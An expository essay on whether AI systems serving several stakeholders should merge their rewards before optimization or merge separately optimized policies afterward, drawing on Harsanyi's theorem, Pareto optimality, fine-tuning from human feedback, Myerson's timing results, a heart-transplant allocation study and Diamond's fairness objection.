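# Combining stakeholders' values in AI systems before or after optimization

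## The two orders and the terms needed to compare them

Many AI systems serve people who want different things, such as the members of a household or the millions of users of a public chatbot. A stakeholder is any person or group whose values such a system should serve. A reward is a number that scores an outcome or a response by one stakeholder's values, or by one criterion such as safety. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action or response in each situation. A language model is a policy because it assigns a probability to every possible reply to a prompt. Optimization is the search for the policy with the highest expected reward, which is the average reward weighted by probability.

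Developers who build an AI system for several stakeholders have to combine the stakeholders' values either before or after optimization. Merging rewards means combining the stakeholders' rewards into one reward and then optimizing a policy for it. Merging policies means optimizing one policy per stakeholder and then combining the policies.

The order can change what everyone gets. Suppose Ann and Bo share an assistant that can give response A, B or C. Ann's rewards for the three are 1, 0 and c, and Bo's are 0, 1 and c. Each has a favorite that is worthless to the other, and C is a compromise worth c to both.

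If c is 0.7, adding the two rewards gives 1 for A, 1 for B and 1.4 for C, so an assistant optimized for the sum always gives C, and Ann and Bo get 0.7 each. In the other order, optimizing for Ann alone produces a policy that always gives A, and optimizing for Bo alone produces one that always gives B. An even mixture follows each policy half the time, so each person gets 1 or 0 with equal chance, or 0.5 on average. This is less than the 0.7 each would get from C, which neither policy ever gives.

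When c is 0.4, the coin toss is better for both people, since it still gives each 0.5 while C gives each only 0.4. Optimizing for the sum avoids C here, because C scores 0.8 against 1 for A or B. But always choosing A, always choosing B and every mixture of the two have the same expected sum, so the summed reward doesn't favor a fair coin over giving Ann her way every time. Unequal weights change little. If Ann's reward has weight w and Bo's has 1 − w, C has the highest weighted sum whenever c exceeds the larger weight. This holds for any w between 0.3 and 0.7 when c is 0.7, and for no w when c is 0.4.

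### Lotteries, utilities and the Pareto frontier

Economists have long studied this problem in terms of lotteries. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with the probability of each, so in any one situation a policy is a lottery over responses. Mongin and Pivato's *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty* sets out the standard theory, due to von Neumann and Morgenstern. If a person's preferences over lotteries satisfy certain axioms, there is a utility function U on outcomes such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility, p₁U(x₁) + … + pₖU(xₖ), where p₁ to pₖ are the probabilities of the outcomes x₁ to xₖ. Here, a stakeholder's reward corresponds to U.

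The theory does not fix the zero or the unit of U, because multiplying U by a positive number or adding a constant leaves the preferences it represents unchanged. But Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, point out that doubling one person's reward can change which policy is best for the sum, even though that person's own best policy stays the same. In Ann and Bo's case at c = 0.7, tripling Ann's numbers makes the sum 3 for A and 2.8 for C, so C is no longer best. Ann's units do not, however, affect the coin toss between the two separately optimized policies.

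The Pareto frontier is the set of policies at which no one can be better off without someone else being worse off. If the assistant may not randomize, A, B and C all lie on the frontier at either value of c. If it may randomize, the frontier at c = 0.4 is the line of mixtures between A and B, and C falls below it. At c = 0.7, the frontier runs from A to C to B, and the mixtures of A and B fall below it. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) gives the general rule that only policies that are neighbors on the frontier should be mixed. Someone who has only Ann's and Bo's finished policies cannot check whether they are neighbors, because neither policy shows how much its owner would have liked C.

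Stakeholders can also share by alternating between actions instead of randomizing. Roijers and colleagues adapt an example from a 1982 paper by White, in which three actions give rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). This is Ann and Bo's choice with c at one third and every number tripled, but it repeats forever. A policy that alternates between the first two actions does better on both rewards than one that always takes the third, if a reward keeps more than half its value when it arrives one step later.

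### Fine-tuning from human feedback

For language models, the usual way of optimizing for people's values is fine-tuning from human feedback, which *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail. Developers start from a reference model, typically a pretrained model further trained on example answers. Annotators compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. The developers use these comparisons to fit a reward model, which predicts a score for any response. The larger the gap between two responses' scores, the more likely an annotator is to prefer the higher-scoring one. The developers then train the language model, called the policy, to maximize its expected reward minus β × KL(policy ‖ reference model). The subtracted term is the KL penalty, which grows as the policy's probabilities move away from the reference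 model's. KL is the average, over the responses the policy gives, of the logarithm of the policy's probability divided by the reference model's, and β sets the strength of the penalty. (Halpern and colleagues write the strength as 1/β, so a larger β in their paper means a weaker penalty.) If the reference model gives A, B and C a third each, a policy that always gives C has a KL of log 3, about 1.10, while an even mixture of A and B has a KL of about 0.41. With any positive β, the best policy favors high-scoring responses but keeps some probability on every response the reference model might have given.

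When annotators disagree, this procedure already merges their values before optimization. Halpern and colleagues present a theorem for the ideal case, with unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can score each response independently. In that case, the fitted scores rank responses by Borda count, not by the sum of annotators' rewards. A response's Borda count is the chance that a random annotator prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. Suppose Ann and Bo each supply half the labels and always mark the response they score higher. Ann ranks the responses A, C, B and Bo ranks them B, C, A. Every pair splits evenly, so all three responses get the same score, whether c is 0.7 or 0.4. The labels therefore don't show whether C is a good compromise or a poor one. Merging rewards first can recover the good compromise only if the rewards record how much people like each response, and plain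 comparisons may not provide that information.

### Three points at which values can merge

The choice between merging rewards and merging policies leaves out a possibility, and much confusion comes from overlooking it. Developers can merge values in three places:

- in the reward, outcome by outcome, so that each response gets one combined score;
- in a social welfare function of expected returns, where the return is the total reward a policy collects over a run, and the function turns each stakeholder's expected return from a whole policy into one score for the group;
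- among finished policies, each optimized for one stakeholder.

Developers choose a welfare function of expected returns before optimization, then search for the policy that maximizes it. However, there may be no single reward that ranks policies the same way. For example, suppose the function scores a policy by the smaller of Ann's and Bo's expected returns. Always giving A scores 0, as does always giving B, but tossing a fair coin between them scores 0.5. No single reward can reproduce that ranking, because it would score the coin toss as the average of its scores for A and B, and an average cannot exceed both.

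Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove the general result for systems that act over many steps. A single reward on states and actions can reproduce a rule that ranks policies by several expected returns only if a weighted sum of the original rewards can. They compare this result to Harsanyi's theorem, which derives a weighted sum of utilities from the Pareto principle that if everyone prefers one option to another, the group should too. No single reward can reproduce the rule that ranks policies by the smaller of two stakeholders' expected returns, unless one stakeholder's return is never above the other's under any policy. Their standard is demanding because the single reward must rank all policies as the rule does, not just agree on the best one. They defend it by arguing that training in complex environments often cannot find the best policy, so the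 ranking of the others matters.

Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning, the field that trains systems by trial and error on several rewards at once, name two ways of merging rewards before optimization. Both scalarise the rewards, meaning they turn them into one number with some function u. Let G be the list of stakeholders' returns from one run. The expected scalarised return, E[u(G)], applies u to each run and then averages the results. The scalarised expected return, u(E[G]), averages the returns first and then applies u. If u is a weighted sum, the two are equal, as *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023) notes, because the expectation of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the expectations. For other functions, the best policy can differ between the two. Roijers and colleagues show this by multiplying two rewards together and comparing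 a fifty-fifty gamble between (3, 0) and (0, 3) with a sure (1, 1). Leaving discounting aside, the gamble's expected returns are 1.5 and 1.5, with a product of 2.25, so it beats the sure option's 1 under the scalarised expected return. But the product is 0 in every run of the gamble, so the sure option wins under the expected scalarised return.

Which criterion fits depends on whether the average outcome or each individual outcome matters to the people affected. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) gives the example of a commuter. If the employer is relaxed about lateness, early days make up for late ones, so the average journey matters. If the employer fines every late arrival, each journey matters. For a patient who will undergo a treatment only once, the individual outcome also matters more than the average.

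In longer tasks, the function can also be applied at each step, before any totals exist. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a separate criterion. Ten requests from Ann and Bo at c = 0.4 show why. If the assistant applies the smaller-of-the-two rule to each response, it gives C ten times, and each person gets a total of 4. If it applies the rule to the totals for the whole run, it gives A five times and B five times, and each person is certain to get 5. If it applies the rule to expected totals, alternating is no better than a single coin toss that settles all ten requests in one person's favor, because each person's expected total is 5 either way, even though the toss leaves one with 10 and the other with nothing.

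### Ways of merging finished policies

There are four main ways of combining policies after optimization:

- A mixture of policies chooses one of several policies at random, with fixed probabilities, and follows it.
- A product of policies multiplies the policies' probabilities, each raised to its weight, and rescales them to sum to one.
- Weight averaging takes the average of the numerical parameters of separately trained models to make one model.
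- Distillation trains one model to imitate others; in multi-teacher distillation the teachers are several specialist models, usually one for each type of task.

Under a mixture, each stakeholder's expected return is the weighted average of what the separate policies would give, as in the coin toss. A product favors responses that are likely under all the policies. It is undefined for Ann's and Bo's policies because no response has a positive probability under both. A KL penalty avoids this problem by giving a positive probability to every response the reference model can produce, and under the right conditions the product then equals the policy that merged rewards would have produced. Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, compute a product one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time by adding weighted logits, the raw scores that a language model converts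 into probabilities. Averaging two models' parameters does not in general average their probabilities, so the effect of weight averaging on behavior has to be measured.

Developers use both orders. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) lists DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 among the models trained on rewards from several domains at once, and GLM-4.5 and MiMo-V2-Flash among those made by training separate specialists and then merging them. Each reward in these cases covers a kind of task, such as mathematics or coding. These tasks have different prompts, so the specialists need not disagree about any one response the way Ann and Bo do. Evidence from such models can help show whether the two orders differ in the resources they need and the skill they produce, but it is much less useful for deciding how to settle a conflict between people.

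### Two senses of before and after

Welfare economists draw a different before-and-after distinction. Mongin and Pivato explain that an observer can judge people's interests ex ante, by their prospects before uncertainty is resolved, or ex post, by their outcomes once it is. The scalarised expected return is an ex ante criterion, and the expected scalarised return is an ex post one. These terms are easy to confuse with the order of steps in the formula. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition*, for example, correctly describes the ex post criterion as applying the function before the expectation. Developers who use either criterion in this way merge values before optimization.

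The two distinctions are independent. The table uses the smaller-of-the-two rule for a single request from Ann and Bo, and varies when the merging happens and what the rule is applied to. In the rows marked "after", Ann's and Bo's policies already exist, and the only choice left is the probability of following each.

| Values merge | Rule applies to | Result at c = 0.7 | Result at c = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
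| Before optimization | Outcomes (ex post) | C, 0.7 each | C, 0.4 each |
| Before optimization | Expected returns (ex ante) | C, 0.7 each | Fair coin between A and B, 0.5 each on average |
| After optimization | Outcomes (ex post) | No best mixture: one person always gets 0 | No best mixture: one person always gets 0 |
| After optimization | Expected returns (ex ante) | Fair coin between A and B, 0.5 each on average | Fair coin between A and B, 0.5 each on average |

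At c = 0.4, the two rows for merging before optimization differ only because outcomes are evaluated in one and prospects in the other. At c = 0.7, the two ex ante rows differ only because merging happens early enough to find C in just one of them. Maximizing a welfare function of expected returns, which merges values before optimization, selects the coin toss when C is poor and C when C is good. An argument for evaluating people's prospects, such as one for giving Bo a fair chance, is therefore not by itself an argument for merging policies.

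## Harsanyi's theorem and the case for merging rewards first

The best-known argument for adding up stakeholders' rewards before optimizing is a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi about groups that choose between lotteries. If a group maximizes expected utility, as a consistent individual would, and never overrules its members when they agree, it must rank lotteries by a weighted sum of the members' utilities. Developers who accept these premises can use that sum as the reward and optimize a single policy for it. They also have reason to distrust any policy that does not maximize any weighted sum, such as the coin toss between Ann's and Bo's favorites when the compromise C is worth 0.7 to each.

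### The premises and the proof

Mongin and Pivato state the theorem for a "social observer", who may be a person or an institution and who ranks lotteries on the group's behalf. It has four premises:

- Each person's preferences over lotteries satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so each person maximizes the expected value of some utility function.
- The observer's preferences satisfy the same axioms, so the group has its own utility function, W.
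- The Pareto principle holds. If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the observer. If at least one person prefers lottery p to lottery q and nobody prefers q to p, the observer prefers p.
- Everyone uses the same probabilities, because the probabilities are part of the description of each lottery.

It follows that there are positive weights a₁ to aₙ and a constant b such that, for every lottery p, W(p) = a₁U₁(p) + … + aₙUₙ(p) + b.

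Ann and Bo's case shows why. Ann's utilities for responses A, B and C are 1, 0 and c, and Bo's are 0, 1 and c. We add a blank reply, D, worth 0 to both. The zero of a utility scale is arbitrary, so we can set W(D) = 0.

Suppose c is 0.4, and consider a lottery that gives A with probability 0.4, B with probability 0.4 and D with probability 0.2. Ann and Bo each get an expected utility of 0.4 from this lottery, so each is indifferent between it and C. By the Pareto principle, the group must be indifferent too. Because the group maximizes expected utility, W(C) must equal the group's expected utility from the lottery, which is 0.4 × W(A) + 0.4 × W(B). This is a weighted sum of Ann's and Bo's utilities for C, with weight W(A) on Ann's and W(B) on Bo's. Both weights are positive, since Ann prefers A to D while Bo is indifferent, and Bo prefers B to D while Ann is indifferent.

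When c is 0.7, no lottery over A, B and D is as good as C for both people, because the chances of A and B would have to add up to 1.4. But a lottery with a 5/7 chance of C and a 2/7 chance of D gives each person 0.5, the same as a fair coin toss between A and B. The group must therefore be indifferent between the two lotteries, so 5/7 × W(C) = 0.5 × W(A) + 0.5 × W(B). Multiplying both sides by 7/5 gives W(C) = 0.7 × W(A) + 0.7 × W(B), with the same weights as before.

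The general proof has the same two steps. If the group must be indifferent whenever everyone is, its utility can depend only on the list of individual utilities. If the group also maximizes expected utility, a half-and-half mixture of two lists must score halfway between them, and other mixtures must score in proportion. Only a weighted sum plus a constant behaves like this. Mongin and Pivato note that indifference alone allows negative weights, and that the other half of the Pareto principle makes it possible to choose positive ones. The weights need not be unique. For example, if two people have identical utilities, only the sum of their weights matters.

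The proof also shows what each premise contributes. If Ann and Bo disagreed about the chance that the lottery yields A, they would no longer both value it at 0.4, and the theorem fails when people's beliefs differ like this. If the group cared about giving people a fair chance, as the economist Peter Diamond thought it should, it might prefer tossing a coin between two responses to choosing either one outright, and then it would not be maximizing expected utility.

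*On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that when the Pareto principle is violated only slightly, the group's utility is still close to a weighted sum. The exact wording of the principle matters more. *Aggregating Concepts of Fairness and Accuracy in Prediction Algorithms* (2025) applies the theorem to criteria instead of people, and concludes that someone who cares about both the accuracy and the fairness of an algorithm should value it by a linear combination of the two kinds of measure. But the paper also cites a result by the economist John Weymark that this need not follow from a weaker principle, which applies only when every criterion strictly favors the same option. For example, if every response gives Ann and Bo utilities that add up to exactly 1, no lottery is ever better for both. The weaker principle then never applies, and the group may attach any value to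 a response that gives each of them 0.5.

### Weighted sums and the Pareto frontier

When lotteries are available, every Pareto-optimal policy maximizes some weighted sum of the stakeholders' expected rewards. Suppose we plot each policy as a point, with Ann's expected reward on the horizontal axis and Bo's on the vertical axis. A lottery between two policies can reach any point on the straight line between them, so the set of attainable points is convex, with no dents or holes. Any Pareto-optimal point of a convex set lies on a straight line that has the whole set on one side. The equation of that line is w₁x + w₂y = k, where neither weight is negative. No attainable point has a weighted sum above k, and the Pareto-optimal point reaches k.

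Some Pareto-optimal points maximize a weighted sum only if someone's weight is zero. Suppose the frontier is a quarter circle running from (0, 1) to (1, 0). The point (1, 0), where Ann gets everything, is Pareto-optimal, but it maximizes only the sum that gives Bo a weight of zero. In other sets, a zero weight for Bo can produce a tie between a Pareto-optimal point and points that are worse for Bo and no better for Ann. Che, Kim and colleagues (2020) show in *Characterizing Pareto Optima* that a point is Pareto-optimal exactly when it can be selected by maximizing a finite sequence of weighted sums, each of which breaks the ties left by the one before. The early sums may include zero weights, but the last must have all positive weights. When a policy mixes a finite number of responses, each Pareto-optimal point maximizes a single sum with all positive weights.

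Without lotteries, a weighted sum can miss good compromises. Suppose an assistant must book one of four holidays for Ann and Bo, who refuse to leave the choice to chance.

| Holiday | Ann's reward | Bo's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Sailing | 10 | 1 |
| Lakes | 7 | 4 |
| Coast | 5 | 8 |
| Museums | 1 | 10 |

All four holidays are Pareto-optimal, since any switch makes either Ann or Bo worse off. But no weighted sum of their rewards selects the lakes. With weight w on Ann's reward and 1 − w on Bo's, the lakes score at least as well as sailing only if w is at most 1/2, and at least as well as the coast only if w is at least 2/3. Yet the lakes are the only holiday that gives Ann more than 5 and Bo more than 1, so a couple who insisted on both would have to choose the lakes.

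If Ann and Bo accept a lottery, the gap closes, because a 40% chance of sailing and a 60% chance of the coast gives Ann 7 and Bo 5.2 on average, which is as good as the lakes for Ann and better for Bo. A language model already samples its responses at random, so it can in principle offer lotteries like this one. But tuning the weights is a poor way to get them. At w = 7/12, sailing, the coast and every lottery between the two have the same weighted sum, so maximizing the sum does not favor this lottery over the other options. With a slightly higher w the best policy always books sailing, and with a slightly lower w it always books the coast.

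### Choosing before or after uncertainty is resolved

Roger Myerson's *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems* (1981) also arrives at the weighted sum, but without starting from the premise that groups maximize expected utility. Myerson studies rules that choose one point from a convex set of attainable utilities, and asks whether it matters if the rule chooses before or after some uncertainty is resolved.

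Suppose the shared assistant will have one free hour tomorrow, which it can divide between Ann and Bo. If a client calls, the full hour is worth 4 to Ann or 2 to Bo. If no client calls, it is worth 2 to Ann or 4 to Bo. The two cases are equally likely.

A utilitarian rule, which maximizes the sum of utilities, gives Ann the hour if the client calls and Bo the hour if not. Each has an expected utility of 2. The rule leads to the same plan whether the assistant decides today or waits until tomorrow.

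The result of an egalitarian rule, which gives both people the highest equal utility, depends on when the assistant applies it. If the assistant waits, it divides the hour so that each person gets 4/3, whichever case arises. When the client calls, Ann gets a third of the hour and Bo gets two thirds. If the assistant decides today and equalizes expected utilities, it can adopt the utilitarian plan, under which each person expects 2, so both prefer an early decision. But if the client calls and the assistant applies the egalitarian rule again, it will take two thirds of the hour back from Ann.

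Myerson's linearity condition requires the utilities people expect from a late decision to equal those they get from an early one. Together with Pareto optimality, this implies that the rule is utilitarian, meaning it maximizes a weighted sum of people's utilities. His weaker concavity condition requires only that nobody expects less from an early decision than from a late one. The egalitarian rule satisfies this condition, since both people gain by deciding early. Myerson proves that only utilitarian and egalitarian rules satisfy concavity, Pareto optimality and independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that removing options the rule did not choose does not change its choice.

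For two-person groups, *Linear and Utilitarian Choice Functions* (2022) later showed that the rules that are linear and satisfy a weak form of the Pareto principle are exactly the utilitarian rules that break ties in a way the paper calls egalitarian. Mongin (1994) reads Myerson's discussion of timing as partly supporting Harsanyi. The support depends on how much one minds a plan that changes when news arrives. Peitler (2023), in *Rational Bargaining*, calls a condition of this type dynamic consistency. It says that someone who plans for every possible situation should end up with the plan that looks best overall. An egalitarian can answer that the utilitarian plan always leaves either Ann or Bo with nothing, and that this matters once the client has called or failed to call.

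Timing in Myerson's theorems refers to when uncertainty is resolved. Both rules combine Ann's and Bo's utilities before the assistant settles on a plan, so the theorems do not directly compare merging rewards with merging policies, but they still provide a way to test a merged policy. Optimizing for Ann alone always gives her the hour, and optimizing for Bo alone always gives it to him. An even mixture of these policies gives each person an expected 1.5, whether the coin toss comes before or after the news about the client. The mixture therefore satisfies linearity, but it fails Pareto optimality because the utilitarian plan gives each of them 2.

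### The weights and the scales

Harsanyi's premises do not determine the weights. In the earlier example, tripling Ann's rewards when c is 0.7 makes the sum favor A instead of C, although her preferences between lotteries stay the same. Giving her a weight of one third would make the sum favor C again, but both sets of weights satisfy the theorem. The theorem has no premise about whether one unit of Ann's reward matters as much as one unit of Bo's.

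According to Mongin and Pivato, Harsanyi accepted in 1955 that each observer would have a personal set of weights. He later proposed scaling people's utilities so that the weights came out equal. This is always possible, but none of his premises justifies it. He also argued separately for equal weights by imagining an impartial observer who has an equal chance of being each member of society, with that member's preferences. If this observer maximizes expected utility, the value of a policy is the unweighted average of everyone's utilities. But the observer has to compare living with Ann's preferences under one policy with living with Bo's under another, and observers may disagree about that comparison.

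One practical answer is to rescale each person's utilities so that the worst option gets 0 and the best gets 1, and then add them up. Economists call this relative utilitarianism. Tripling Ann's rewards then has no effect, because her rescaled numbers stay the same. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, derive it from axioms. They require the group ranking to satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the Pareto principle and anonymity, which means that swapping people's identities makes no difference. No such ranking can also ignore both people's preferences about unavailable options and which other options are on the menu, so they relax one of these two demands at a time. In each case, the ranking can still ignore an option if every person is indifferent between it and some lottery over the remaining options. Only options that extend somebody's range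 of utilities can then make a difference. With n people and at least 2n + 4 possible options, each relaxation leads to exactly one rule. One rescales utilities over the options on the current menu, and the other over every option that could arise in that setting.

Rescaling over the menu and rescaling over all possible options can favor different choices. Peitler and Schlag borrow an example from the economist David Pearce about five kindergarten children. Under option x, four of them get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under option y, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. If x and y are the only options on the menu, rescaling over the menu gives each of the four children 1 for x and 0 for y, so x wins by four to one. Rescaling over all possible options includes cases where one of the other children dies instead. On that scale, losing one toy matters very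 little, so y scores close to 5 and x scores 4.

The wider scale has its own drawback. Suppose Ann would love some response that the assistant cannot give, and values it at ten times her favorite, A. Bo doesn't care about it. Rescaling over all possible responses cuts Ann's numbers for A and C to 0.1 and 0.07. The sums are then 0.1 for A, 1 for B and 0.77 for C, so Bo gets his favorite because Ann wants something unavailable. Ann would also get a better result by not reporting that she wants it.

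Studies of bargaining also give some support to rescaling. *Timing effect in bargaining and ex ante efficiency* (Baris, 2018) derives the relative utilitarian solution from John Nash's four axioms for a bargaining solution, with independence of irrelevant alternatives replaced by a weak form of Myerson's linearity. *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution* (Pivato, 2007) finds that, among all solutions that ignore the units of people's utilities, this one gives each person the highest expected utility when bargaining problems arise at random. These results help justify 0-to-1 scales for people who must choose a scale without comparing their welfare directly, but they don't establish that everyone would benefit equally from getting their own best available option.

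### Whether the utilities measure welfare

Amartya Sen and Weymark raised a different problem, which would remain even if everyone agreed on the weights. Under utilitarianism, the best outcome is the one with the greatest total welfare, but Harsanyi's theorem concerns sums of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, which represent people's choices between lotteries.

Ann's utility of 0.7 for C means that she is indifferent between getting C for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of B. She may be indifferent for at least two reasons. C may do her 70% as much good as A. Or her welfare may be 100 under A, 49 under C and 0 under B, and she may dislike risk enough to treat a certain 49 as equal to a 70% chance of 100. In that case her utility is the square root of her welfare divided by 10. If the same is true of Bo, adding utilities favors C, which totals 1.4 against 1 for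 A or B, but adding welfare favors A or B, which each total 100 against 98 for C.

In *Lessons from economics*, Broome traces the point to Kenneth Arrow, who wrote in 1951 that one could describe the same behavior by squaring the utility scale and saying that people maximize the expected square root of the new utilities. Arrow thought that giving the original scale special ethical significance would leave the distribution of income to be "governed by the tastes of individuals for gambling". Harsanyi replied that these utilities express how much importance people attach to their various goals. Broome finds this reply weak because it relies on the everyday associations of the word "utility".

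Broome thinks Harsanyi had a better reply available. A natural answer to what makes one gain in welfare larger than another is that it counts for more when the two are weighed against each other. Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility shows how gains and losses count against each other when one person faces a risk. Harsanyi's theorem implies that the same utilities, with suitable weights, also determine how one person's gain counts against another's loss. Because these utilities determine both, they are a plausible measure of welfare. Someone who disagrees can still accept the theorem and interpret it as an argument for prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. In the example with square roots, the sum of utilities is higher when two people have 49 each than when one has 100 and the other has nothing. On this interpretation, the theorem implies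 that the badness of inequality between people has to match the badness of risk to each of them, even though the two seem unrelated.

Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, goes further and calls the objection "a semantic storm in a teacup". She argues that before decision theory, words such as "well-being" probably did not refer to a single numerical scale. People could say that one outcome was better for Ann than another, but their usage did not settle whether the gap between A and C was larger than the gap between C and B. If so, Harsanyi proposed one way of making the early utilitarians' idea precise and showed that it led to a sum, rather than confusing utility with some other quantity they had in mind. Mongin and Pivato take an intermediate position. They accept that Sen's argument shows these utilities might not measure welfare, but hold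 that some critics have wrongly concluded that they do not. Additional axioms can rule out the other scales, and each set of axioms has to be judged on its merits.

Greaves's argument is a good answer to the charge of confusion. It is less useful to developers who already have another measure of welfare, such as years of life, and must decide whether to add up that number or utility. It also does not justify adding up just any reward. The theorem applies to utilities that represent choices under risk, while a reward model fitted to comparisons of responses gets its scale from how often annotators prefer one response to another. Those annotators have usually not chosen between lotteries. Adding up their scores may be sensible, but Harsanyi's theorem supports it only if the scores also predict what people would choose when outcomes are uncertain.

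### Averaged values in a heart transplant policy

Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization*, merged people's values before optimizing a policy for allocating donor hearts in the United States. In earlier studies, researchers had asked people which of two patients should get an organ. Zilberstein and colleagues instead asked about the results of the whole system, because they thought people should choose the goals and let optimization work out how to reach them. Each question showed two sets of results on six measures, such as the years of life gained per donor and the share of patients who survive a year on the waiting list. Respondents picked the set they preferred or said the two were too close to call.

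The 26 people who finished the survey, all from academic communities, answered about 40 questions each. From the answers, an algorithm estimated how much weight each person gave to each measure, with every person's six weights adding up to 1. The researchers then took the mean across people:

| Measure | Mean weight | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Life-years gained per donor | 0.37 | 0.17 |
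| One-year survival on the waiting list | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Transplant within one year | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Transplant rate for biologically disadvantaged patients | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Transplant rate for socioeconomically disadvantaged patients | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Miles traveled per donor heart | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Since each person's utility is a weighted sum of the six measures, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the 26 utilities, which is Harsanyi's formula with every respondent weighted equally. What it means to weight people equally depends on how each person's utility is scaled. Suppose one person cares only about survival, and another cares equally about survival and distance. If each person's weights add up to 1, they are (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5), and on average survival counts three times as much as distance. If the squares of the weights add up to 1 instead, the second person's weights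 are about (0.71, 0.71), and survival counts only 2.4 times as much. Zilberstein and colleagues used both conventions while estimating preferences, and averaged weights that added up to 1. They describe the mean as one of many ways to combine the weights.

The researchers then trained a policy for the averaged utility on records from January to March 2019 and tested it in a simulation of the following nine months. The policy achieved 95% of the utility possible with perfect knowledge of future donors and patients, while the current national policy achieved 66%. Life-years gained per donor rose from 4.5 to 10.1, and the transplant rate for socioeconomically disadvantaged patients rose from 58.8% to 66.2%. Hearts traveled 731 miles instead of 610, but distance was the measure respondents cared about least.

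Most of the improvement did not depend on combining values precisely. A simple rule that gives each heart to the patient predicted to gain the most life-years reached 92%. The averaged weights made more difference to who benefits. Under the optimized policy, the transplant rate was 66.2% for socioeconomically disadvantaged patients and 59.5% for biologically disadvantaged ones, compared with 60.8% and 56.2% under the simple rule. The current policy's low score is unsurprising because nobody designed it to satisfy these 26 people.

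The estimated utilities predicted 75.8% of respondents' answers to ten further questions, or 80% when the researchers left out answers of "too close to call". Language models that were also given respondents' written explanations did no better. So a weighted sum of the six measures is a fair description of what these people wanted. But every question compared results that were certain, so the study provides no evidence about how respondents would choose between risky policies. The averages also hide disagreement. For biologically disadvantaged patients, the standard deviation of the weights is larger than the mean, so some respondents must have given this group far more weight than the final policy does.

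### The theorem in alignment writing

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) report in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that researchers who want AI systems to follow humanity's combined preferences usually appeal to Harsanyi's theorem. In this version of the argument, the AI system takes the place of the social observer. If the system and the people all maximize expected utility, and the system respects the people's unanimous preferences, then it must maximize a weighted sum of their utilities.

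Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject this target, partly because they doubt the premises. They argue that rational agents need not maximize expected utility. People also face options they cannot compare, and then no single utility function represents what they want. The argument for this target also requires comparing different people's utilities, which needs a moral justification that utility theory does not provide.

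Their other objections concern the data developers collect. Suppose a company asks users whether they would enjoy a language model that writes copyrighted stories, and most say yes. Adding up the answers may be a reasonable way to measure enjoyment, but it is a bad way to decide whether the model should write the stories, because the users were not asked about the law or the interests of authors. Similarly, if most annotators do not notice a certain kind of demeaning language, counting their judgments equally will produce a model that uses it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also consider building a single AI system that optimizes for all of humanity. They expect this to be computationally intractable, contrary to the incentives of every company able to do it, and dangerous because it would concentrate power.

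They propose that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social roles, such as the role of a good assistant, negotiated and agreed on by the people affected. This contractualist approach justifies a rule by whether people could reasonably reject it, not by its total benefits. For example, copyright holders might get a veto over the copying of their work, no matter how many users would enjoy the copies. For judgments about harm, developers might rely on the annotators most exposed to it, or even give all the weight to the person who objects most strongly. Different systems could follow different standards, so people with conflicting values would not have to share one objective.

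The objections are strongest against treating whatever annotators prefer as a measure of what is good for everyone. They are weaker against a weighted sum of carefully measured interests, such as the one in the heart transplant study, where people had to share a single system and someone had to set the trade-offs. An agreement would be a better basis for those trade-offs if the parties could reach one, but a procedure that grants vetoes needs a fallback for when every proposal meets a reasonable objection. The contractualist approach does not favor merging policies either, because the parties settle their differences when they negotiate the standards, before developers train the system to follow them.

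## Diamond's objection: when people deserve a fair chance

In 1967 Diamond challenged Harsanyi's premise that a group should maximize expected utility. In his example, two people have equal claims to one indivisible good. Suppose Ann and Bo each need a kidney and only one is available. The kidney is worth 1 to whoever gets it, and going without is worth 0. The hospital can give it to Ann outright or toss a fair coin.

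| Plan | Heads | Tails | Expected utilities | Sum of expected utilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the kidney to Ann | Ann 1, Bo 0 | Ann 1, Bo 0 | Ann 1, Bo 0 | 1 |
| Toss a coin | Ann 1, Bo 0 | Ann 0, Bo 1 | Ann 0.5, Bo 0.5 | 1 |

The sums are equal, so a hospital that maximizes the sum has no reason to toss the coin. Unequal weights don't give it a reason either. If Ann's weight is 0.6 and Bo's is 0.4, giving Ann the kidney scores 0.6 and tossing the coin scores 0.5. The coin toss always scores halfway between giving the kidney to Ann and giving it to Bo, so it can tie with the better option but never beat it.

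Diamond thought the coin toss was strictly better because it gives Bo "a fair shake". He argued that an individual may reasonably care only about final results, but a society also cares about how it reaches them. In *Fairness and risk attitudes*, Bradley and Stefánsson (2023) count his example among the greatest obstacles to deriving utilitarianism from the theory of rational choice.

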